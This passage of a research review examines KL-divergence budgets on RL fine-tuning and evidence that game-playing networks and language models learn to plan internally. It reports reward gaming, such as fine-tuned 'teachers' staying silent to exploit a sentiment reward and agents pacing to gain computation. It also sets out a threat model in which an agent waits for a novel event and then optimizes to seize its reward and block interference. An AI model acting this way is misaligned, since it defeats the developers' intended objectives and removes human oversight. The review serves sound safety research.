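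The divergence required depends only on how rarely the base policy acts as the planner. A brilliant planner requires no more than a mediocre planner, or a habit of answering in Latin, that appears equally often. Once the policy has begun to act as the planner, its later choices add almost nothing to the divergence, because the base policy would probably continue the same way. The planner could consider a million options and pick the most extreme without using any more of the budget.

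The argument assumes that the base policy contains such a planner. Researchers have found some evidence that pretrained language models already plan, but that evidence doesn't give a value of p for a planner with its own long-term goal. The planner would also have to earn more reward than ordinary episodes. Under the formula for the best policy, it becomes as likely as they are only when its reward is higher by about β ln(1/p), which is 0.92 for p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.1.

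Because divergence adds up over tokens, an average of 0.01 nats per token allows 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, enough to make a behaviour with a base probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ certain. Keeping the same episode within 10 nats would require an average of 0.001 nats per token. If a developer gives an agent longer tasks without lowering the per-token average, the limit on total divergence therefore loosens. The policy can also concentrate most of the divergence in the few tokens that decide which course to take, because only the average is limited.

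A per-episode budget has a similar gap because it resets every episode. A policy that shows a behaviour in 1% of its episodes will show it about ten times in a thousand episodes. If one occurrence is enough to cause a disaster, developers have to set a smaller budget the more times the system will run.

### When the base policy imitates people

These calculations take the base policy as the standard of safe behaviour. In practice the base policy is a model of how people write and act, and staying close to the model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.5% because the training data don't rule it out. The model is still a good imitation by the usual measure, since the divergence of the person from the model is only about 0.005 nats. A new policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence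 from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes that action.

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about what they call "little constraint in novel situations". They assume an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might be producing the human actions it has observed. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so shorter programs count for more, and the imitator updates the weights with each new observation. This ideal is called Solomonoff induction.

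Theorem 1 concerns an event E that has never happened before and has just occurred. For any utility function U and any target v below the best expected utility available, there is a policy π that beats the target and satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le\Delta\ \text{bits},\qquad \Delta=d+\ell(U)+\ell(E)+\ell\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)$$

Here ξ is the imitator and h is the history so far. Each ℓ is the length of the shortest program that computes the utility function, recognizes the event, or computes the target multiplied by the probability of the history. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The proof yields Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, so its figure is looser.

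The proof takes each program that might describe the humans and builds an altered copy. Until E happens, the copy behaves exactly like the original. After that, it searches for a policy that beats the target, then follows that policy. The copy is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions, and past data hasn't favoured either one. When E occurs, the imitator therefore gives a weight of at least 2^(−Δ) to the possibility that the humans will now start optimizing U. A reinforcement learning agent can adopt that optimizing behaviour as its policy, using at most Δ bits of its KL budget.

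The KL budget needed is again ln(1/p), with p at least 2^(−Δ), but here the training data doesn't have to contain the strong optimizer. An open-minded imitator can't rule it out, and so gives it some probability. Cohen and colleagues worry about this because an agent that gets nearly the maximum reward may take control of the reward and prevent people from interfering. The utility function that just adds up rewards is also very short to write.

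The agent doesn't need a novel event at the start. As long as nothing is urgent, it can imitate the base policy without using any of its KL budget, wait for an event that is both new and simple, and use the budget then. More training data leaves fewer novel events, but Proposition 2 shows that this helps extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest novel event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as the event, since there is always some later step with a short description, such as step 10¹⁰⁰. That step may be extremely far away, though, and the proposition doesn't establish how soon a simple novel event will occur. The paper's practical evidence is that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

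The size of Δ matters a great deal, and Cohen and colleagues don't estimate it for a real system. If Δ is 30 bits, switching to optimizing would use about 21 nats of the budget. If Δ is 1,000 bits, switching could use as much as 693 nats, and if the imitator gave the switch a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a lifetime budget of 10 nats would limit the probability of switching to about 1.5%. A budget of 0.01 nats per token, however, would allow the agent 693 nats after about 69,000 tokens. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument against per-token budgets than against a tight lifetime budget.

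A different measure of distance would not necessarily do better. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that if developers limited this distance instead, only optimal actions would become more likely, even with a perfect imitation of the trusted person. In their setting, the optimal actions are the dangerous ones. A KL limit at least rules out any action that the imitation has no chance of taking.

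### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned the Mixtral-8x7B base model to test whether parts of this argument hold in practice. The agent played a teacher talking with a student, and the base model wrote the student's replies. After each reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

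They first tried the usual constant penalty per token, but once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. So they built the limit into the policy itself, which could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the episode. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of those four because the agent learned to get much less reward than the others.

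The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silent exchanges were so short that many of them fitted into an episode. With a budget of 20 nats, most of the agent's divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little. The agent also switched from double to single spacing between turns to make room for more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small for it to change the spacing or make sure that the replies stayed empty, but it still used almost the whole budget to move towards silence.

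A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour that occurs in about one in 22,000 episodes occur every time. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher repeatedly answering with silence after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates. The theorem predicts this gap, although they estimated the distance from people by judgment and did not measure it.

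They then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The teachers were silent about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20 nats. The switch uses up divergence only once, so a longer episode gives the agent more time to benefit from it. For this reason, they advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

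Finally, GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually chose the teacher with less optimization, as the table shows. The 95% confidence intervals extend 2 to 5 percentage points either way.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
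| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The experiment shows that a model can use a modest KL budget to enter a simple pattern and then stay in it with almost no further divergence. It doesn't show a model using the budget to start planning. Staying silent requires no search, and the trained part of the policy was a single layer that adjusted Mixtral's token probabilities. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test one step of their argument, that nearly optimal policies have short descriptions. They also concede that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm and that Mixtral is not explicitly Bayesian. They argue that if a perfectly careful and open-minded predictor has this problem, more careful predictors in future may have it too.

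### A more cautious imitator

Their remedy replaces the base policy with a pessimistic imitator. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and no policy with a finite KL budget can take it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

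If the set contains the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within K nats of the imitator is then also within K nats of the person. Cohen and colleagues can make the set as unlikely as they like to omit the true model by admitting less plausible models, but the models in a larger set disagree more, and the imitator asks for help more often. They describe their approach as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

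Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator, even approximately, for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest a group of separately trained models as a possible start but hesitate to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic. In some situations no action may fit within the budget, so a person must be available to help, although the theory implies that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero over time. Staying close to human behaviour could also limit a system more capable than people. The remedy also depends on the person's own behaviour, because if the person does something dangerous with probability p, a K-nat budget can still amplify that probability.

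Developers can instead make the reward model pessimistic, so that it gives low scores to uncertain answers. In the tests reported in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, policies trained on such a reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one. A pessimistic reward model protects against errors in the training reward, but it doesn't limit a search that the trained system runs to pursue an objective of its own.

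### Rewards with extreme errors

Kwa and colleagues show that even a tiny KL budget sets no limit on the average proxy reward when the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². A reward above one million then has a probability of 10⁻¹². Raising this to 10⁻⁴ adds at least 100 to the average reward but less than 0.002 nats of divergence. By shifting probability to even higher rewards, a policy can reach any average reward with as little divergence as one likes. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, the policy may be no more useful than the base policy, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. By contrast, they prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can raise the true utility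 of the best policy without limit. The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that fooled one of these models. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have diverged from the base policy by over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They add that training may not find the low-divergence policies behind catastrophic Goodhart, since these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that a reward with an upper limit rules them out.

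*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order that equals KL divergence at order 1. Higher orders give more weight to actions whose probability has risen sharply. At infinite order, the measure is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any action's probability has risen, and this factor is what a quantilizer limits. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a Rényi budget of any order above 1 keeps the average reward finite.

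The change also tightens the limit on rare behaviour. Under an order-2 budget of K nats, a behaviour with base probability p can rise to a probability of at most the square root of p·eᴷ. For a one-in-a-billion behaviour and 10 nats, that is about 0.5%, compared with 52% under a KL budget. But making a behaviour certain takes ln(1/p) nats at every order, so a developer who allows 10 nats still can't exclude a planner that the base policy produces once in 10,000 episodes.

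Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a small reward model for training and a stronger one as the judge. Because ordinary reward models seem light-tailed, they created extreme rewards artificially by raising the scores to powers of up to 10. Under a KL penalty, the judge's score rose and then collapsed while the training reward generally kept climbing. Higher-order penalties produced a steadier relationship between the judge's score and the training reward.

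### Budgets as developers apply them

In practice, training code estimates the divergence from sampled outputs and often clips extreme values to keep training stable. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats this clipping as a separate source of error. Clipping matters for rare behaviour because a sharp rise in the probability of an unlikely action produces a large value, which clipping then reduces. If the measured divergence is 10 nats, the true divergence may therefore be larger.

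The explicit penalty may also have less effect than its role in the theory suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), it often gives much the same result as stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. Lambert describes research by Shenfeld and colleagues that found reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the original policy even without a penalty. Reinforcement learning trains the model on outputs it already produces, so each update stays near what the model was doing. This tendency often keeps the divergence small in practice, but it does not set a limit.

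A more serious gap is that developers usually average the divergence over the prompts used in training, so the probability bound covers only episodes drawn from the same mix of prompts. Cohen and colleagues instead define their limit over the worst possible sequence of observations, so it applies whatever the agent encounters. Researchers have directly tested KL penalties against unwanted generalization, but there is no mathematical guarantee for unfamiliar prompts. A planner that begins to optimize only in situations missing from training would add nothing to the measured divergence.

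## Game-playing networks that learned to plan

The toy model is based on the assumption that training can build a search into a network, and the argument about KL budgets is based on the assumption that a base policy may already contain a planner. Researchers have looked for planners inside networks that play Sokoban and chess. Nobody programmed these networks to plan, and the games are simple enough to compare a network's internal activity with the moves it later makes. They also examined copies of the Sokoban network saved during training, which gives some idea of how much training a planner needs.

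### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Each level in these studies has four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 × 8 squares.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board. The usual version has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square. In one "tick" of computation, each layer updates every square's numbers, mainly using the numbers for that square and its immediate neighbours. The network runs three ticks before each move and keeps its memory from one move to the next, which makes it recurrent.

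The agent learns by model-free reinforcement learning, so it starts with no simulator of the game and no search procedure. In the usual setup, solving a level earns 10 points, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, pushing a box off a target costs 1, and every step costs 0.1. Guez and colleagues suspected that the trained agent planned, because it solved more levels when they made it stand still for a few "thinking steps" before acting. But a large set of learned habits might have had the same effect, so behaviour alone couldn't show whether the agent planned.

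### Reading a plan from the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC agent for 250 million moves and then looked for plans in its memory. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The main tool was the linear probe, a very simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later in the level, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square and had just 160 parameters, so it is very unlikely that the probe itself computed a solution. It still did far better than a probe that used the visible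 contents of the square.

When the predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. Bush and colleagues liken this to a parallel form of bidirectional search, a method that works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. The network also changed paths that had problems. In some levels, the plan first assigned two boxes to the same target, and a few ticks later it reassigned one of them.

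These observations come from pictures of selected levels, but a separate test supports them. Bush and colleagues built levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor and another box and target at its entrance. Pushing the entrance box onto its target first blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to reach that rate with a corridor of 10 squares, and three with a corridor of 14. A search that spreads backward from the far end would take longer in a longer corridor, but a habit such as "don't block entrances" would not.

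In another test, Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board. The network still planned paths from boxes to targets, even though it could no longer move anything or earn any reward. In some of these levels the plan later disappeared, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The network seems to search for ways to connect boxes to targets whenever a board contains both.

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent took the short route by default. They then changed its memory, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size.

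| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results varied widely among the random patterns, so the gap for the box's route at the first layer is less convincing than the rest. But writing a different plan into the agent's memory usually made the agent carry it out. Writing part of the correct plan into its memory could also make the agent succeed in corridor levels that it always failed without thinking steps.

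### Buying time to think

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and measured how far ahead it planned. A probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of the pushes 50 steps before they happened. Changing the plan in the middle of difficult standard levels redirected the box about 49% of the time. Many of the failures were attempts at pushes that would have ruined the level, and the success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if it worked in at least one of the three other directions.

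Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a loop, returning to the same square without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty of 0.1. Most loops began within the first five steps of a level, when mistakes do the most damage. The agent's plan was worse at the start of a loop than at comparable moments elsewhere, and its accuracy improved about 60% faster per step during loops. Forcing the network to think for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early loops. They conclude that most of this "pacing" gives the network time to finish its plan.

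The rewards make this plausible. The agent loses 0.6 points on a six-step loop and earns 10 for solving a level. Ignoring the smaller rewards for single boxes, the loop therefore increases expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than about 6 percentage points. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by only 4.7% on average, so the agent would probably lose reward by pausing on every level, but it can gain reward by pausing when its plan is poor. The step penalty was meant to make the agent quick, but the agent learned to accept some of that penalty in exchange for more run-time computation. A limit on the computation behind each move would not have stopped this, because the agent obtained more by making extra moves.

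### An inner optimizer with a slightly different goal

Search, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, requires a system to compare options by an objective it represents, so a plan in memory does not prove that the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that the DRC probably did not search in this sense. They found no record of how good each plan was and no mechanism that compared several complete plans.

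*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reached a different conclusion. It read the plan directly from the network's stored numbers, without probes. The network has 96 "channels", each of which holds one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

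From the weights that connect these channels, they worked out how the network builds a plan:

- The network activates squares next to boxes and targets as the beginnings of paths.
- An active square activates the next one in the same direction. Weaker connections allow a path to turn.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a path and erase the dead end, so that an alternative can grow.
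- Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Each of these rules is as simple and local as the habits in Turner's account of training. By applying them repeatedly across the game board, the network explores alternatives, drops those that fail and settles on one that succeeds. So evidence that a network consists of simple learned rules is not evidence against search.

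On this basis, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims to settle whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and it offers the DRC as a model organism, a simple example for studying a wider phenomenon. It treats the strength of a path's activation as a learned value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network chooses the path with the stronger activation. This fits the definition of an inner optimizer reasonably well, but the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score, so the network represents an objective explicitly only in a loose sense. The paper also doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the chosen plan for no good reason.

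The learned value differs from the training reward in one respect. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path activations include no penalty for length. The agent usually takes short routes anyway, because paths grow at a limited speed and a short one tends to connect first. To test whether length or connecting first determines the choice, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The agent took the longer path. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it took the shorter one.

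They call the difference benign, and in Sokoban it is, because it only adds a few moves in a situation that they had to construct. It resembles the example of the red doors. "Connect first" and "take the shortest route" give nearly the same result on ordinary levels, so training put little pressure on the network to favor one over the other. The difference was still there after 2 billion steps of training.

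### How little training the planner needed

A copy of a network saved partway through training is close to what a developer would get by stopping training then, so saved copies are fairly direct evidence about how limiting training steps affects a network.

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million, a fifth of the full run. They trained new probes for each copy, because the probes predict the agent's future moves and those change as it learns. Then they gave each copy five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, and measured how much its plan improved between the first tick and the last. The ability to improve a plan appeared early in training. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy could solve only with the thinking steps. This benefit appeared at about the same stage as the ability to improve plans, and copies with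 clearer plans in memory gained more from the extra time.

The two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues used a much longer run, and the signs of planning appeared in a smaller share of it.

| Sign of planning | Appeared within | Full run | Share of run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans in memory that improve with thinking steps (Bush and colleagues) | 50 million steps | 250 million | 20% |
| Most of the benefit from thinking steps (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024) | 70 million steps | 2 billion | 3.5% |
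| Competition between directions (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) | 19 million steps | 2 billion | under 1% |

The competition between directions developed suddenly. The relevant connections stayed near zero for the first 10 million steps, had the full pattern by 19 million, and then only grew stronger. This resembles the version of the toy model in which search needs a minimum amount of training before it works. Capping training at 100 million steps would have cut it by 95%, but the network would still have developed its planning machinery.

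The same results are evidence against the expectation that tuned habits develop first and search develops late. But the DRC may be a special case, because its board-shaped memory and repeated ticks suit path-finding unusually well. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a general environment.

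Later training still improved the agent. The plans that Bush and colleagues could read after 50 million moves were somewhat less accurate than those of the finished agent. In the longer run, the benefit from thinking steps grew slightly until about 200 million steps of training. It then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, perhaps because the network learned better rules for when to think. Stopping early would therefore have produced an agent that still planned, but less well.

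The percentages in the table need some caution because they depend on how long the researchers chose to train. If Taufeeque and colleagues had stopped at 20 million steps, the competition between directions would have appeared near the end of the run. The figures also count moves in the game, not gradient steps. Nineteen million moves is a lot of experience for a network that starts untrained, so the results are weak evidence about how a few hundred gradient steps would affect a model that already has many abilities.

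### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search, in the style of AlphaZero. The policy part of the network assigns a probability to every legal move, and the search uses these probabilities to decide which lines to explore. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network without the tree search. The network computes its move probabilities in a single pass through 15 layers, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

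The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version of it did not. To find out where the network stored important information, they ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied its internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this made the network's answer worse, that square had held information the network needed.

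The third move of the solution, counting each side's moves separately, is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. The square where that move would land was unusually important to the network's choice of first move. Disturbing this square at layer 10 would have lowered a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. Disturbing the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle would have lowered it only to about 37% on average. One component of the network often carried information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, blocking this single connection, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, would have lowered a 50% probability to 18% or less. A simple probe could also read the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

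In a follow-up study, Diogo Cruz (2025) identified further components involved in Leela's look-ahead. These studies don't establish that the network looks ahead in every position, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does. They chose positions that are hard to judge without calculation and discarded most of the rest. They also show that the network looks ahead along the best line, but not that it searches by comparing many lines. Because they examined only a finished network, they couldn't determine how early in training the look-ahead arose.

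Leela also learned from a different kind of training signal than the DRC did. Its policy network was trained to predict which moves an external tree search would examine most, and it learned to do some of the looking ahead itself. Any base policy that learns by imitating a planner's output may likewise come to do some planning itself.

### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, since revised, that Leela often doesn't act on what its search finds. Arguments about inner optimizers tend to assume that a network containing a search will do so. They adapted the logit lens to show which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared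 with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, chosen under the same selection rules.

The network still looked ahead to some extent on the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them and got similar results. The landing square of the third move still mattered, and a probe could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. A separate part of the network, which predicts who will win, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen move in 97% of cases. Some of the forgotten solutions were checkmates in two moves.

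About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, but in 68% of the puzzles the network instead chose a move that was neither a check nor a capture. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. They call this a safety prior, referring to safe chess rather than AI safety.

They then tested whether this preference caused the override. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the change in the network's activity that would make it give more weight to the opponent's threats, and applied the opposite change just before the last layer. With this adjustment, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

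With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment probably changed the network's judgement more broadly, beyond releasing moves it had already found. The causal tests cover only one network, although forgotten puzzles occur in several versions of Leela. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained exactly how the preference for safe play works inside the network.

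Still, the results show that a network can contain a search without always acting on it. Leela's choice of move also depends on everything else the network has learned, which sometimes outweighs the output of its look-ahead. Combining these influences usually helps. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2268 and the version without the last layer had 1670, so the last layer makes the network much stronger overall even though it discards some checkmates.

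Limits on training could fail here in a way that the toy model leaves out. Leela's mildness in these puzzles depends on a learned preference on top of the look-ahead, and a single fixed adjustment weakened that preference. A short round of fine-tuning might do the same, although Sandmann and colleagues didn't try this. A KL budget wouldn't necessarily prevent it. In one forgotten checkmate, the network still gave the correct move a probability of 5.8%, so a policy that always played that move would diverge from the original by only about 2.8 nats in that position.

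The override also did not come from the training objective. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's usual training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct a preference that worked well elsewhere. Adding an external search to the finished network had a similar effect to the adjustment. The engine found the forgotten moves when it could examine enough positions, though the last layer made it search longer.

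### Limits set by depth and recurrence

A network's design limits how much it can search, however it is trained. The main connections in the DRC pass information only one square at a time. With three layers and three ticks, the network has nine successive stages of computation before each move, so it has to build a long path over several moves. This is why longer corridors required more thinking steps, and why pacing can help the agent by giving it more time to compute.

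Recurrence lets the agent continue the same search while it waits, but waiting doesn't help indefinitely. On standard levels, the success rate dropped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zig-zag levels. It solved levels up to 15 × 15 squares but failed on larger ones, no matter how long it waited. On large boards, the signal faded as a path grew, and the plan could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares.

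Taufeeque and colleagues raised that limit by multiplying some of the network's weights by 1.2, without further training. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. Training on small boards had made the connections only as strong as those boards required. Larger factors could make the plan unstable, so scaling the weights didn't remove the limit entirely. But the search procedure could work at larger scales than the training levels required, so a developer who tested the agent only on small boards would have underestimated what it could do.

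Leela's policy network has no such loop. It makes one pass through 15 layers, so it can't spend more computation on a hard position. Its operators can, however, add the tree search and choose how many positions the search examines. In both games, people can therefore increase the total amount of search after training, as the operator of the hospital planner can.

### A wrong goal, competently pursued

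Neither Leela's caution nor the DRC's indifference to path length is a seriously wrong goal. The standard example of one is the network that went right regardless of the coin, which Langosco and colleagues trained on a game called CoinRun for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Goal misgeneralization means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. When the researchers moved the coin, the network still got past the obstacles and reached the end of the level, often without collecting the coin.

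Training the network for more or less time on the original levels probably would not have taught it to pursue the coin, but moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to correct its goal. This suggests that what a system pursues depends more on the variety of its training data than on the amount of training.

CoinRun provides good evidence that a network learned a wrong goal, but it doesn't prove that an inner optimizer went wrong, because a habit of running right and jumping over whatever is in the way could produce the observed behaviour without any planning. The DRC provides good evidence of planning, but with a nearly correct goal. In these studies, researchers have not found both planning and a wrong goal in the same game-playing network.

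None of these researchers capped training to measure how extreme the outcomes became. That would require training copies of a network up to different limits and measuring how far each one optimized its own objective when it had the opportunity. The saved copies of the DRC come closest, but the researchers measured the quality of the plans and the number of levels solved. All the networks also learned from scratch, with no KL budget keeping them close to an earlier model.

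The games would make such a test difficult. A Sokoban agent has nothing left to gain once all four boxes are on targets, and a chess game ends at checkmate. A planner that optimizes as hard as it can does no harm in these games, because the best outcome by its own standard is also the one its developers wanted, apart from a possible difference of a few steps. A better test would need a task in which the score can keep rising after the useful work is finished.

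## Small updates to language models that change a great deal

Unlike the game-playing networks, a pretrained language model already has many abilities before developers limit its further training with a KL budget or a short run. A few gradient steps can move the model's weights only a short distance. How much its behaviour changes depends on which behaviours pretraining has made possible to produce with such a small change.

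### Distance in weights and change in behaviour

Each gradient step multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate, and training software often shrinks very large gradients first. If no step can move the weights further than some distance d, then n steps can't move them further than n × d. Limiting the number of steps can therefore keep the weights near their starting values. But this doesn't guarantee that the network's behaviour will stay similar, because a network can be far more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others.

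Suppose a model either answers a question at once or reasons in writing first, and it reasons with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a score that the network computes. At z = −4 it reasons 1.8% of the time. Suppose z depends on 10,000 weights, and raising any one of them raises z by the same amount. If training raises every weight by 0.0008, z rises by 8 and the model reasons 98.2% of the time. If each weight instead moves up or down at random by 0.0008, the weights travel the same total distance, but z typically changes by only about 0.08 and the model still reasons about 2% of the time. Gradient descent moves weights in directions where their small effects add up, so a trained update resembles the first case more than the second.

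In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how well the size of an update predicts how much a model loses old abilities while learning a new task. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognize pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured size. Some networks whose weights had changed only a little forgot more than others whose weights had changed a lot. The KL divergence between the old and new policies, measured only on digits, accounted for 96% of the variation. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

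These figures use the divergence of the base policy from the new one. The opposite direction, which a KL penalty usually limits, accounted for 93% in the small network. A KL budget therefore tracks forgetting much better than a cap on weight movement does, even when developers measure the divergence only on training prompts. But forgetting is measured as an average over ordinary test questions, so a model could acquire a rare, drastic behaviour without forgetting much.

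### What pretraining has already built

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning that a language model does without writing the plan down. For one test, they had a model continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can reliably choose "an" over "a" only if it has already chosen the noun.

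They define latent planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the model's activity isn't enough, because one could read many future outputs from a model that just prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which needs no plan.

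Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. To see what the models were representing, they used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's activity as features, each ideally standing for one concept. All five models did well when the right article was "a", which is more common than "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest models always chose "a".

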